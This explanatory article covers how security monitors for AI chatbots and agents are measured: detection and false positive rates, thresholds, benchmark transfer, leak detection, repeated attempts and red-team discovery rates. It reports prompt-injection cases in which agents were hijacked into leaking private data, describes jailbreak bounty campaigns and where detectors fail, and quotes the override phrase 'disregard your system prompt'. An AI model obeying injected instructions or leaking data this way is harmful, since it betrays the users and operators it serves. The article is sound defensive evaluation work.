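# Detection rate, false positive rate, canary hits and leak indices: measuring the security of deployed AI systems

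## What does a security monitor do, and how are its results counted?

A security monitor for an AI system is any filter, classifier, rule or human reviewer that inspects the system's inputs, outputs or actions and can raise an alarm. Operators of chatbots and AI agents (models that call software tools on a user's behalf) use monitors to detect attacks and leaks. They report the share of attacks that the monitor flags, the share of harmless traffic that it also flags, and sometimes the share of planted markers that appear where they shouldn't. Some operators combine several of these numbers into one leak-risk index. There appears to be no standard index of this kind, and the term covers various composites that operators define themselves.

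Security monitoring is older than language models. James Anderson outlined tools for reviewing computer audit trails in 1980, and Dorothy Denning published an influential model of an intrusion detection system in 1986. AI security has borrowed terms such as "alarm" and "false alarm" from that field but has not yet settled how to apply them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) gathered complaints from three expert workshops, including that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". They also cite a warning from the literature that performance measures can mislead when metrics are not standardised.

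### A support assistant and its monitors

For example, a company that sells household appliances might run a support assistant on its website. A language model reads a system prompt and then the customer's message. The system prompt is hidden text that sets out the company's refund rules and how the assistant should behave toward customers. The assistant can look up customer records, open attachments, issue refunds and send email.

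Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. A customer can type it directly, or the attacker can leave it in something the assistant will read later, such as an attached invoice. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call the most dangerous version the confused deputy, in which the agent reads the attacker's text and then uses authority that somebody else gave it. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, describe two cases involving real products. A specially written email got Microsoft 365 Copilot to pass internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything, and a message in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories.

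Leaks are the other worry, and some of them need no attacker. The assistant may show one customer another's address because the lookup tool has no access check. It may also repeat its system prompt. Natanzi and Tang point out that this does little harm if the prompt holds only general guidance, but it does a good deal of harm if the prompt holds a password. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, therefore advises developers in its 2026 list of top risks to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context and to keep credentials out of it, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The same list ranks prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten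 on a count of recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, and it also shows that a security count can depend on who does the counting.

The company can put a monitor at several points. One can read the customer's message before the model does, and another can read whatever a tool returns, which is where injections in attachments arrive. A check on tool calls can hold a refund before it goes through, and a filter on the final answer can look for card numbers or parts of the system prompt. Someone reviewing the logs is too late to stop anything but can see a whole conversation at once, if the logs are detailed enough. Natanzi and Tang want the logs to include tool arguments, the identifiers of retrieved documents and the detectors' outputs.

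The harm a false alarm does depends on how the operator responds to it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, considers deployments that drop a flagged tool output or stop the task and ask a human, so a false alarm keeps the user's task from being completed. Kale and Vishwanath study a lightweight first filter that does nothing more than send suspicious items to a slower second check, so a false alarm leads to only one extra check.

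### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Let the company's monitor inspect 10,000 customer messages, of which 100 are attacks. Each message is an attack or harmless, and the monitor flags it or passes it, which leaves four possible outcomes. (These figures, like all those for the support assistant, are invented.)

| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 189 |
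| Passed | 10 (false negatives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the basic rates are fractions of these cells, and they differ mainly in what stands below the line.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, true positive rate) | flagged attacks ÷ all attacks = 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| False positive rate | flagged harmless ÷ all harmless = 99 ÷ 9,900 | 1% |
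| Precision | flagged attacks ÷ all flagged = 90 ÷ 189 | 47.6% |
| Flag rate | all flagged ÷ all messages = 189 ÷ 10,000 | 1.89% |
| Base rate | all attacks ÷ all messages = 100 ÷ 10,000 | 1% |

Some papers report the false negative rate instead of the detection rate. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that the monitor misses, here 10%, so the two rates add up to 100%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. This monitor flags 1% of harmless messages, and those 99 false alarms make up 52.4% of its 189 alarms. The second percentage is so high because attacks are scarce in the traffic. The 1% matters to customers whose messages the monitor blocks, while the 52.4% matters to the analyst who reviews the alarms.

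### The threshold

Few monitors decide yes or no directly. Most calculate a score, often between 0 and 1, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates two things one can ask of such a detector: whether it ranks attacks above harmless prompts, and whether it makes acceptable decisions to allow or block once it has to work inside a product. The second depends on the threshold as well as the detector. Here is the company's monitor at three settings, the middle row being the one from the table of outcomes:

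| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 495 | 97% | 5% | 16.4% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 99 | 90% | 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 85.7% |

Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, both correct and false, and raising it can only remove them. A detection rate therefore means almost nothing without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a monitor that flags everything detects 100% of attacks.

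The trade-off can be much worse than in this example. Liu ran PIGuard, a published injection detector, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, travel, Slack and an office. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs. With the threshold high enough to hold false alarms at 1%, it caught 2.1% of the injected ones. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to one harmless output, a confirmation that the user's password had been updated, so almost any threshold would have flagged it.

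Results also depend on how the threshold is chosen. *PVDetector* (2026) sets it on 100 randomly sampled harmless queries so that at most one raises an alarm, which keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%. That is a small sample for estimating a 1% rate, since one unlucky query more or less would move the threshold. Liu picks the threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the evaluation, and acknowledges that this makes the detectors look better than they would in a real deployment, where the threshold has to be chosen in advance. Kale and Vishwanath compare a threshold set on the applications used to train their detector with one set on normal traffic from the application under test. An operator could use either, because neither requires examples of attacks from the application under test.

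### What counts as one case

So far, each message has counted as one case. A case could also be a tool call, a session, a user or an incident, and the rates depend on the choice of unit.

Suppose the 10,000 messages came from 2,000 sessions of five messages each. Attackers ran 20 of the sessions, and every message in those sessions was an attack, which accounts for the 100 attack messages. Ordinary customers ran the other 1,980. A session counts as flagged if the monitor flagged at least one message in it. The ten missed messages were all five messages in one attack session and one message in each of five others, so the monitor flagged 19 of the 20 attack sessions. Each of the 99 false alarms involved a different customer.

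| | By message | By session |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90 of 100 = 90% | 19 of 20 = 95% |
| False positive rate | 99 of 9,900 = 1% | 99 of 1,980 = 5% |
| Precision | 90 of 189 = 47.6% | 19 of 118 = 16.1% |

Both columns describe the same log. An operator who counted the detection rate by session and the false positive rate by message could report a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, though neither way of counting gives both figures. No fixed factor converts one column into the other, because the result depends on how the errors are clustered within sessions. If the 99 false alarms had come from 20 customers who kept pasting the same odd error message, the false positive rate by session would also have been about 1%.

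Liu's measurements show the same effect in real detectors. The harmless part of the AgentDojo test has 339 tool outputs from 97 tasks, about three and a half per task, and a single flagged output blocks the task. ProtectAI v1, an older open detector, flagged 3.5% of the outputs and would have blocked 12.4% of the tasks. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs and would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. The rate by task is surely the better guide to whether the assistant will still be usable.

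The rule for combining several looks at one case works in the same way. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injections in web pages, shows a model three text views of each page. One of its measures counts an attack as detected if the model flags it in any view. The benchmark also leaves failed, refused and malformed answers out of most of its rates. Both choices are defensible in a benchmark, but in a live system, a message still reaches the assistant when the monitor crashes on it. An operator who drops such messages from the count removes possible misses from the denominator.

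### Who decides what was an attack

To fill in the "Attack" column in the table of outcomes, an operator first has to define an attack. Kale and Vishwanath say a tool output contains an injection if any of its text asks the agent to do something that departs from the user's request. By that definition, a line in an email asking the reader to bring a laptop to a workshop is harmless, although it is an instruction. The choice of definition greatly affects the count. Detectors trained in the usual way flagged a median of 90% of such harmless instructions in applications they had seen in training. These alarms are false positives under Kale and Vishwanath's definition, but an operator who counted every embedded instruction as an attack would record them as correct detections.

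Once the definition is set, the labels can come from people, from another model acting as judge, or from tests in which the operator plants the attacks. Human reviewers can weigh context but cannot read everything, and Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants asked how to combine human annotation with model judges. Model judges can cover much more material, but they disagree with each other. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) had two judges rate the same 14,560 runs of an agent under injection attacks. The judges counted similar numbers of full successes (819 and 772), but one found 298 runs with partial compliance and the other found 1,060. The share of runs in which the attack had some influence was therefore either 7.6% or 12.6%, depending on the judge.

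Planted tests give the most certain labels, because the tester knows where the attack is. Liu replays the same tool calls in a clean copy of the environment and in one with attacks inserted, and labels an output as injected if it differs between the two. Searching the outputs for the attack's text would fail, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats them. Canaries, which are fake secrets planted to reveal a leak, also rely on the tester knowing the answer beforehand. However, a planted test covers only attacks that the tester thought of or copied.

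Wrong labels distort every measure here except the flag rate, which doesn't depend on labels. Suppose that 30 of the company's 99 "false alarms" were attacks too subtle for the reviewer to recognise. The true detection rate is then 120 of 130, or 92.3%; the false positive rate is 69 of 9,870, or 0.7%; precision is 120 of 189, or 63.5%; and the base rate is 1.3%. Errors among the passed messages distort the detection rate more. If instead just 20 of the 9,801 passed messages labelled harmless were attacks, or one in 490, the true detection rate is 90 of 120, or 75%. Reviewers who read only flagged messages will never find those attacks.

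### Detection and resistance

A monitor's detection rate describes the monitor, while the attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim against the system, whether or not anything raises an alarm. An attack can fail undetected or succeed despite being detected. For example, the assistant may ignore an injected line in an invoice that no monitor noticed and carry on with the customer's question. Or a monitor that only writes to a log may flag the attack, but the refund still goes out.

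Attacks often fail. In tests by Kale and Vishwanath, agents carried out the attacker's task in 9–30% of runs, depending on the model. Their labels mark every case where the agent was exposed to injected text, even if it didn't obey, so most of the cases their detectors should flag are failed attacks. They therefore also report detection among successful attacks.

Some papers report a detector's miss rate as an attack success rate. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a proxy "attack success rate" of 0.006, which is the fraction of malicious inputs that its detector did not flag. This is one minus the detector's recall of 0.994, and it does not show whether any attack succeeded.

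The company's monitor misses ten of the 100 attacks. If it blocks the other 90, and the model on its own would obey 20 of the 100, then two attacks succeed when the ten misses are a fair sample of all the attacks. The number falls to zero if the model would obey none of the ten, and rises to ten if it would obey them all. A detection rate of 90% is therefore compatible with an attack success rate anywhere from 0 to 10%, depending on whether the monitor tends to miss the attacks that the model would obey.

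The evidence is mixed on whether the attacks a detector misses are as likely to succeed as the ones it catches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found similar success rates for two production detectors, with 39–44% of missed attacks and 37–46% of caught ones succeeding against a live model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) found differences in detectors that read a model's internal signals. One of them, J-Lens, separated unsuccessful attacks on a Gemma model from harmless text with a score of 0.788, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.519 on successful attacks. The paper suggests that a model which recognises an attack internally is also better able to reject it, so a detector that looks for this recognition will work best on the attacks least likely to succeed. Another detector, Attention Tracker, gave higher scores to successful attacks than to unsuccessful ones.

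Developers mostly publish attack success rates, measured per attempt or over a set number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. For a browser agent running the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports a success rate per attempt of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The safeguards thus cut successful attempts by about 98%. The detection rate can't be calculated from these figures, because any number of the 68.5% of attempts that would have failed without safeguards could also have raised an alarm.

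## What does a detection rate measure?

A detection rate depends on the set of attacks as much as on the monitor. The support assistant's monitor caught 90 of 100 attacks, but at the same threshold it could have caught 60% or 99% of a different 100. In a live system, the set is whatever attackers sent during the period. A published figure usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases, and anyone who chooses a monitor by that figure is assuming that the benchmark resembles their own traffic.

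### The same detectors on three benchmarks

Liu tested that bet on three benchmarks, using fifteen injection detectors released between 2023 and 2026 and two general-purpose language models acting as judges. The first benchmark was again AgentDojo. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu inserted some from a separate collection called InjecAgent, producing 584 injected tool outputs. The third, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

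Liu also made two test sets from AgentDojo. The "matched" set has 432 injected outputs that use three of the benchmark's attack templates, and the "shifted" set has 720 that use five other templates. The table gives detection rates for six of the detectors. Liu reset the threshold for each detector on each set to give a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | AgentDojo, matched | AgentDojo, shifted | τ-bench | BIPIA |
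|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 7.9% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 79.4% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 26.4% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. In 2025 Mozilla.ai compared nine open detectors on BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. That conclusion was fair for BIPIA, but a team that relied on it and installed PIGuard in an agent similar to AgentDojo's would have caught about one attack in fifty.

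Liu measures the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For rankings by detection rate, τ is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. None of these differs significantly from zero. With only fifteen detectors, the test could easily miss a modest real relationship, so the result shows that the rankings are unreliable guides to each other, but not that they are wholly unrelated. Rankings by false positive rate agreed much more closely across the two agent benchmarks (τ = 0.67). An operator can therefore learn more from someone else's false positive rate than from their detection rate, at least if both systems screen tool outputs.

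In the AgentDojo columns, all six detectors did 6 to 10 points better on the shifted set than on the matched set, while changing the benchmark changed some detectors' results by more than 70 points. The shifted set is a mild test of novelty, though, because two of its five templates are variants of one in the matched set and the surrounding tool outputs are of the same kind.

### What the detector has seen before

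Training data seems to explain much of this pattern. PIGuard's developers published their training data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half, so the developers had followed the usual rules. But the same generator produced both halves, and the benchmark inserts both into the same kinds of email and table. When Liu removed the training half from the evaluation, PIGuard's detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 95.1%.

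PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, this time as short standalone prompts. That did not help it detect them inside τ-bench's tool outputs, where it caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with other attacks. The training data for Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, shared no text with any of the three benchmarks, but it did include attacks planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. The evidence comes from only two detectors, because the others' developers didn't publish enough to check. Liu's search also finds only word-for-word copies.

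Developers can expose some of this weakness through how they split their own data. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tests each detector in two ways. One includes every type of attack in both the training and the test data. The other withholds one family of attacks from training and tests on that family, and the paper calls this result "the deployment-relevant number". *Confidently Wrong* cites earlier work in which ordinary splits overstated detectors' scores by several points relative to holding out whole datasets.

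The difference can be much larger. In *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on half the examples of one attack. It caught 90% of the other half but no examples of any other attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) finds a similar problem with harmless text. One detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on held-out data, on a measure that combines detection rate and precision, but still blocked about a third of a set of harmless, security-related texts from an outside source.

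Most of these tests use fixed attacks. Attackers who adapt to a defence lower its measured detection rate, so Liu treats the rates in the table as upper bounds.

### The mix of attacks and their number

Even within one benchmark, the overall detection rate depends on the number of attacks of each type. Liu and colleagues tested PromptArmor, a detector that uses the language model GPT-4o to check whether a text contains malicious instructions. Its detection rate ranged from 0% to 96% across eight groups of attacks. It caught 274 of the 991 malicious texts, or 27.6%. The average is 43.1% if each group counts equally, and the rate is 45.6% if the 390 texts without an explicit instruction are excluded as unfair tests. A product description could give any of these three figures as "the detection rate".

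The number of attacks matters as well. One of the eight groups consists of 84 malicious comments and issue reports, of which PromptArmor caught 51, a rate of 0.607. Suppose these 84 are a random sample from a large supply of similar attacks, and the aim is to know the rate for the whole supply. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of attacks. Here that gives 0.607 ± 0.104, or about 0.50 to 0.71. A competing detector that caught 55% or 65% of a similar sample would be hard to tell apart from PromptArmor. For the group of 31 malicious emails and messages, of which PromptArmor caught 17, the interval runs from 0.37 to 0.72.

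The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many attacks. Measuring the detection rate for malicious comments to within three percentage points either way would take about 1,000 such attacks.

The formula fails when p is close to 0 or 1. Horizon-Labs caught all 584 injected outputs in τ-bench, so p is 1 and the formula gives an interval of zero width. An exact calculation gives a lower limit of 99.4%. That is still too high, because the 584 outputs contain only 62 different attacks, each repeated in several places. If the repeats add no information, the lower limit is about 94%.

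Besides sampling error, the rate can vary by chance between runs, because GPT-4o can answer the same question differently on different occasions. In a later experiment on the same set of comments, Liu and colleagues give PromptArmor a starting rate of 0.702, which would be 59 of 84. They don't explain why this differs from the earlier rate. If this variation is the reason, an interval based on a single run is too narrow.

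### Leaks outside the monitor's view

A monitor can only find an attack or a leak in the material it inspects. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 216 malicious pop-ups. It flagged 1% of them when given their text and 75% when given screenshots of the pages.

Leaks between customers show the problem more sharply. Suppose the support assistant tells a customer that their parcel will arrive on 12 May. If that date comes from another customer's order, this is a leak, but nothing in the transcript reveals it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, proves a limit for any monitor that reads one transcript at a time, however capable it is. In the terms used here, the limit is

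detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of transcripts with a leak differs from the distribution of transcripts without one. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When TV is 0, a monitor that flags 90% of transcripts with a leak must also flag 90% of clean ones.

Monitors can perform well below the limit. Xu also tested a case where TV is 1 because the leaked value is of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program separates these leaks from clean transcripts perfectly. Nine language-model monitors had detection rates only 22 points above their false positive rates on average. When Xu added one sentence to ask seven of the models whether the value was of the right type, their average difference rose from 18 points to 68.

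To detect leaks that one transcript cannot reveal, Xu runs the same request a second time with a different customer's data elsewhere in the system. A change in the answer may mean that the other customer's data influenced it. But language models also vary their wording by chance, so the monitor needs a rule for which changes count. Xu compares a narrow check, which looks only at the information the user asked for, with a broad check, which looks for any difference. The results are averages over language models applying each rule to synthetic conversations about 40 kinds of personal data.

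| Check | Leaks in the requested information | Leaks elsewhere in the answer | Clean traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broad | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

The narrow check would have a detection rate of 99.7% on a test set containing only leaks in the requested information. The rate would be 89.9% if one leak in ten were elsewhere in the answer, and 50.6% if half were. An operator who reports the 99.7% therefore needs to state which parts of the answer the check covers.

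The broad check catches 90.4% of leaks outside the requested information, but it also flags 75.7% of clean traffic, so such a leak raises the chance of an alarm by only about 15 percentage points. GPT-4o's results fell between the two extremes because it did not apply the broad rule literally. It flagged 6% of clean traffic and caught 40% of these leaks.

Xu's mathematical model shows why wider coverage is so expensive. Let an answer have m channels (routes by which data can leave), each equally likely to carry a leak, and let each channel also change harmlessly between two runs with probability q. A check that watches s of the channels then has

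- a false positive rate of 1 − (1 − q)^s, and
- a detection rate of 1 − (1 − s/m)(1 − q)^s.

With ten channels and a 10% chance of a harmless change in each, a check that watches one channel has a detection rate of 19% and a false positive rate of 10%. Watching five channels raises these rates to 70% and 41%, and watching all ten raises them to 100% and 65%. Some leaks are detected only by coincidence. When the check watches five channels, half of all leaks pass through the other five, and it flags 41% of those because a harmless change occurred in a watched channel at the same time.

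The model assumes that harmless changes in different channels are independent, which won't be exactly true of real answers. Even so, an operator who wants wider coverage has to reduce harmless variation, for instance by comparing dates and names instead of the wording around them.

### Repeated attempts

Most published rates are averages over single attempts, while an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted indirect prompt injection, meaning attacks hidden in third-party content such as web pages, in 99.79% of cases on average. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 96.23%. These are resistance rates rather than detection rates, but repetition affects both in the same way. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts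 would be

1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 88%.

An attacker would have an even chance after about 330 attempts on Astra and about 18 on Sol.

Real attempts are not independent. The 0.21% might come from a few scenarios where attacks nearly always work and many where they never do. Repeating an attack would then help little in most scenarios, and an attacker who could find a weak one would need very few attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 5 in the previous section suggest some of this unevenness, because the reported 2.0% within 15 attempts is below the roughly 3.0% expected from independent attempts at 0.2% each. But an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than one whose attempts are independent.

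Measuring success over several attempts directly is safer. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, did this for Astra with 1,810 selected attacks. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The 8.5% and the 99.79% are not directly comparable because they come from different attacks and different ways of counting.

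For jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give help it should refuse, the card reports worst-case success by attacker budget, meaning the number of attempts allowed. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This measure suits jailbreaks because the attacker is usually the user, who can read each answer, change the approach and try again, and who may need only one harmful answer. OpenAI's simulated attackers adjust their strategy this way over several turns, so the result for 100 attempts has to be measured and can't be calculated from the result for one. OpenAI ran these tests on the model without its production safeguards, so they measure only one layer of the defence.

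Repeated attempts help an attacker less against a monitor if the operator acts on its alarms. The support assistant's monitor misses 10% of attacks. If the company ignores the alarms, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. If the company closes the account at the first alarm, the chance is 10%, because the first attempt has to go undetected. An attacker who can open new accounts still has a 65% chance. A model that only resists an attack doesn't stop the attacker from trying again.

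### Counting discoveries

If a defence is very strong, every attack in a fixed test set may fail. Developers can then pay people to search for new attacks that work and count what they find, which is known as red-teaming. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for four versions of the monitors that Anthropic uses to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

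The red-teamers had eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an answer from an unprotected model. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of these attacks per thousand queries.

| Version | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
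| Last generation: separate monitors for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier: reads the output together with the input | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage: a cheap screen, then a costlier check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production: two-stage, using the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If the expected number of discoveries is λ, the probability of exactly k is e^(−λ) λ^k ÷ k!. For the 13 discoveries against the last-generation system, the lower limit is λ = 6.9, at which 13 or more discoveries would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is λ = 22.2, at which 13 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For the two discoveries against the exchange classifier, the limits are 0.24 and 7.2. Dividing these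 limits by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the last generation because its discovery rate is less than half as high. But the interval for its rate covers almost all of the interval for the last generation's. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two systems are equally robust, so a direct calculation is better. If the two systems were equally robust and 15 discoveries fell at random among all the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about 25% of the time.

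The evidence of progress across the whole series is stronger. The three later versions together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the last generation, a count that low would occur less than 5% of the time.

Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because they treat each query as an independent trial. A red-teamer may spend hundreds of queries refining one idea, and one talented person may make several of the discoveries.

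The conditions also changed between campaigns. For the two-stage and production systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with scoring guides, and raised the largest reward to $35,000. They counted queries only from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. This filter is sensible, but it makes the denominator of the classifier's score depend partly on the classifier's own refusals. The result also depends on who searches for attacks. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage system that answered all eight questions in full detail, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

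Discovery time is meant to show how much work an attack takes. Four attacks on the last-generation system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. For the two-stage system, high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one found in the production system took 30.

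Cunningham and colleagues point out that the production system's minimum discovery time, 30 hours, is the longest of the four systems. That is weak evidence, because thirteen discoveries are much more likely to include a quick one than a single discovery is. Discovery times also leave out everyone who searched and found nothing. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total on the production system, and that total is a better guide for an attacker deciding whether to start than the 30 hours spent by the one person who succeeded.

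## How many alarms are real at a given false positive rate?

The support assistant's monitor has a precision of 47.6% when one message in a hundred is an attack. If only one in a thousand were an attack, the monitor would raise about as many false alarms as before but a tenth as many real ones. Precision would fall to about 8%, even though the detection rate and the false positive rate would stay the same.

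### Calculating precision

Precision follows from three other rates by Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Real alarms make up b × d of all traffic and false alarms make up (1 − b) × f, so

precision = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Suppose a monitor with a detection rate of 95% inspects one million messages. The table shows the average results for two base rates and two false positive rates.

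| Attacks per million messages | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |

With 1,000 attacks and a 1% false positive rate, about one in every eleven or twelve alarms is real. If the false positive rate falls to 0.05%, two in three alarms are real. But with only ten attacks, 98% of alarms are false at the same 0.05% rate.

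The same rule is easier to use as a ratio:

real alarms ÷ false alarms = (d ÷ f) × (attacks ÷ harmless messages).

The detection rate d divided by the false positive rate f is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag an attack than a harmless message. Half of all alarms are real when d ÷ f equals the number of harmless messages per attack. At 95% detection, this requires a false positive rate of about 0.095% if there are 1,000 attacks per million messages, and about 0.001% if there are ten.

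The detection rate affects precision much less. If it fell from 95% to 70% in the second row of the table, precision would fall only from 66% to 58%.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

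Axelsson then imagines a small office network that writes a million audit records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. He doubts that detectors could reach one in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions.

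He also calculated the share of unflagged cases that are harmless and found it close to 100% whatever the detector does. In the first row of the table, 99.995% of the messages that the monitor passes are harmless, but the figure would be 99.9% without any monitor.

The weak point in all such calculations is the base rate. Axelsson assumed a value for it, and operators of AI agents know little more about theirs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes successful hijacks as probably a small and unknown share of sessions, and examines how useful alarms are when that share is between 1% and 10%. For a monitor with the support assistant's error rates, precision would be 48% at a share of 1% and 91% at 10%.

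The same paper criticises the usual way of scoring detectors, the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Neither the curve nor the area depends on the base rate, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC even if nearly all its alarms in live traffic are false.

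*PIDS-Bench* calculates this effect for an injection detector that its developers trained from the language model DeBERTa. The detector's implied precision is 0.893 with nine harmless prompts per attack, 0.431 with 99, and 0.070 with 999. The last figure follows from the first in three steps:

1. With nine harmless prompts per attack, a precision of 0.893 means 0.893 ÷ 0.107 = 8.35 real alarms for each false one.
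2. Multiplying by nine gives d ÷ f = 75. A detection rate of 98% with a false positive rate of 1.3% would produce this ratio.
3. With 999 harmless prompts per attack, there are 75 ÷ 999 = 0.075 real alarms for each false one, so precision is 0.075 ÷ 1.075 = 0.070.

Attacks make up 53% of the benchmark's main test set, so the same ratio of 75 gives a precision of about 99% there. A reader who knows the share of attacks in a test set can correct any precision published for it in this way. *PIDS-Bench* calls a mix of 999 to 1 realistic, but it did not measure the mix in any deployed system.

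### Harmless cases that look like attacks

The false positive rate depends on the harmless traffic as well as on the monitor, just as the detection rate depends on the attacks. The calculation so far treats it as fixed. Some harmless messages, known as "hard benign" cases, share words or structure with attacks. *PIDS-Bench* includes, for example, a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky in a legal research tool.

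The benchmark has 1,472 such prompts, 872 selected by topic from public collections of conversations and instructions and 600 written by its developers to be hard. The DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of the hard prompts from public collections and 48% of the purpose-written ones. A simple list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test set but flagged 23% of the hard benign prompts, so security vocabulary alone explains some of the false positives.

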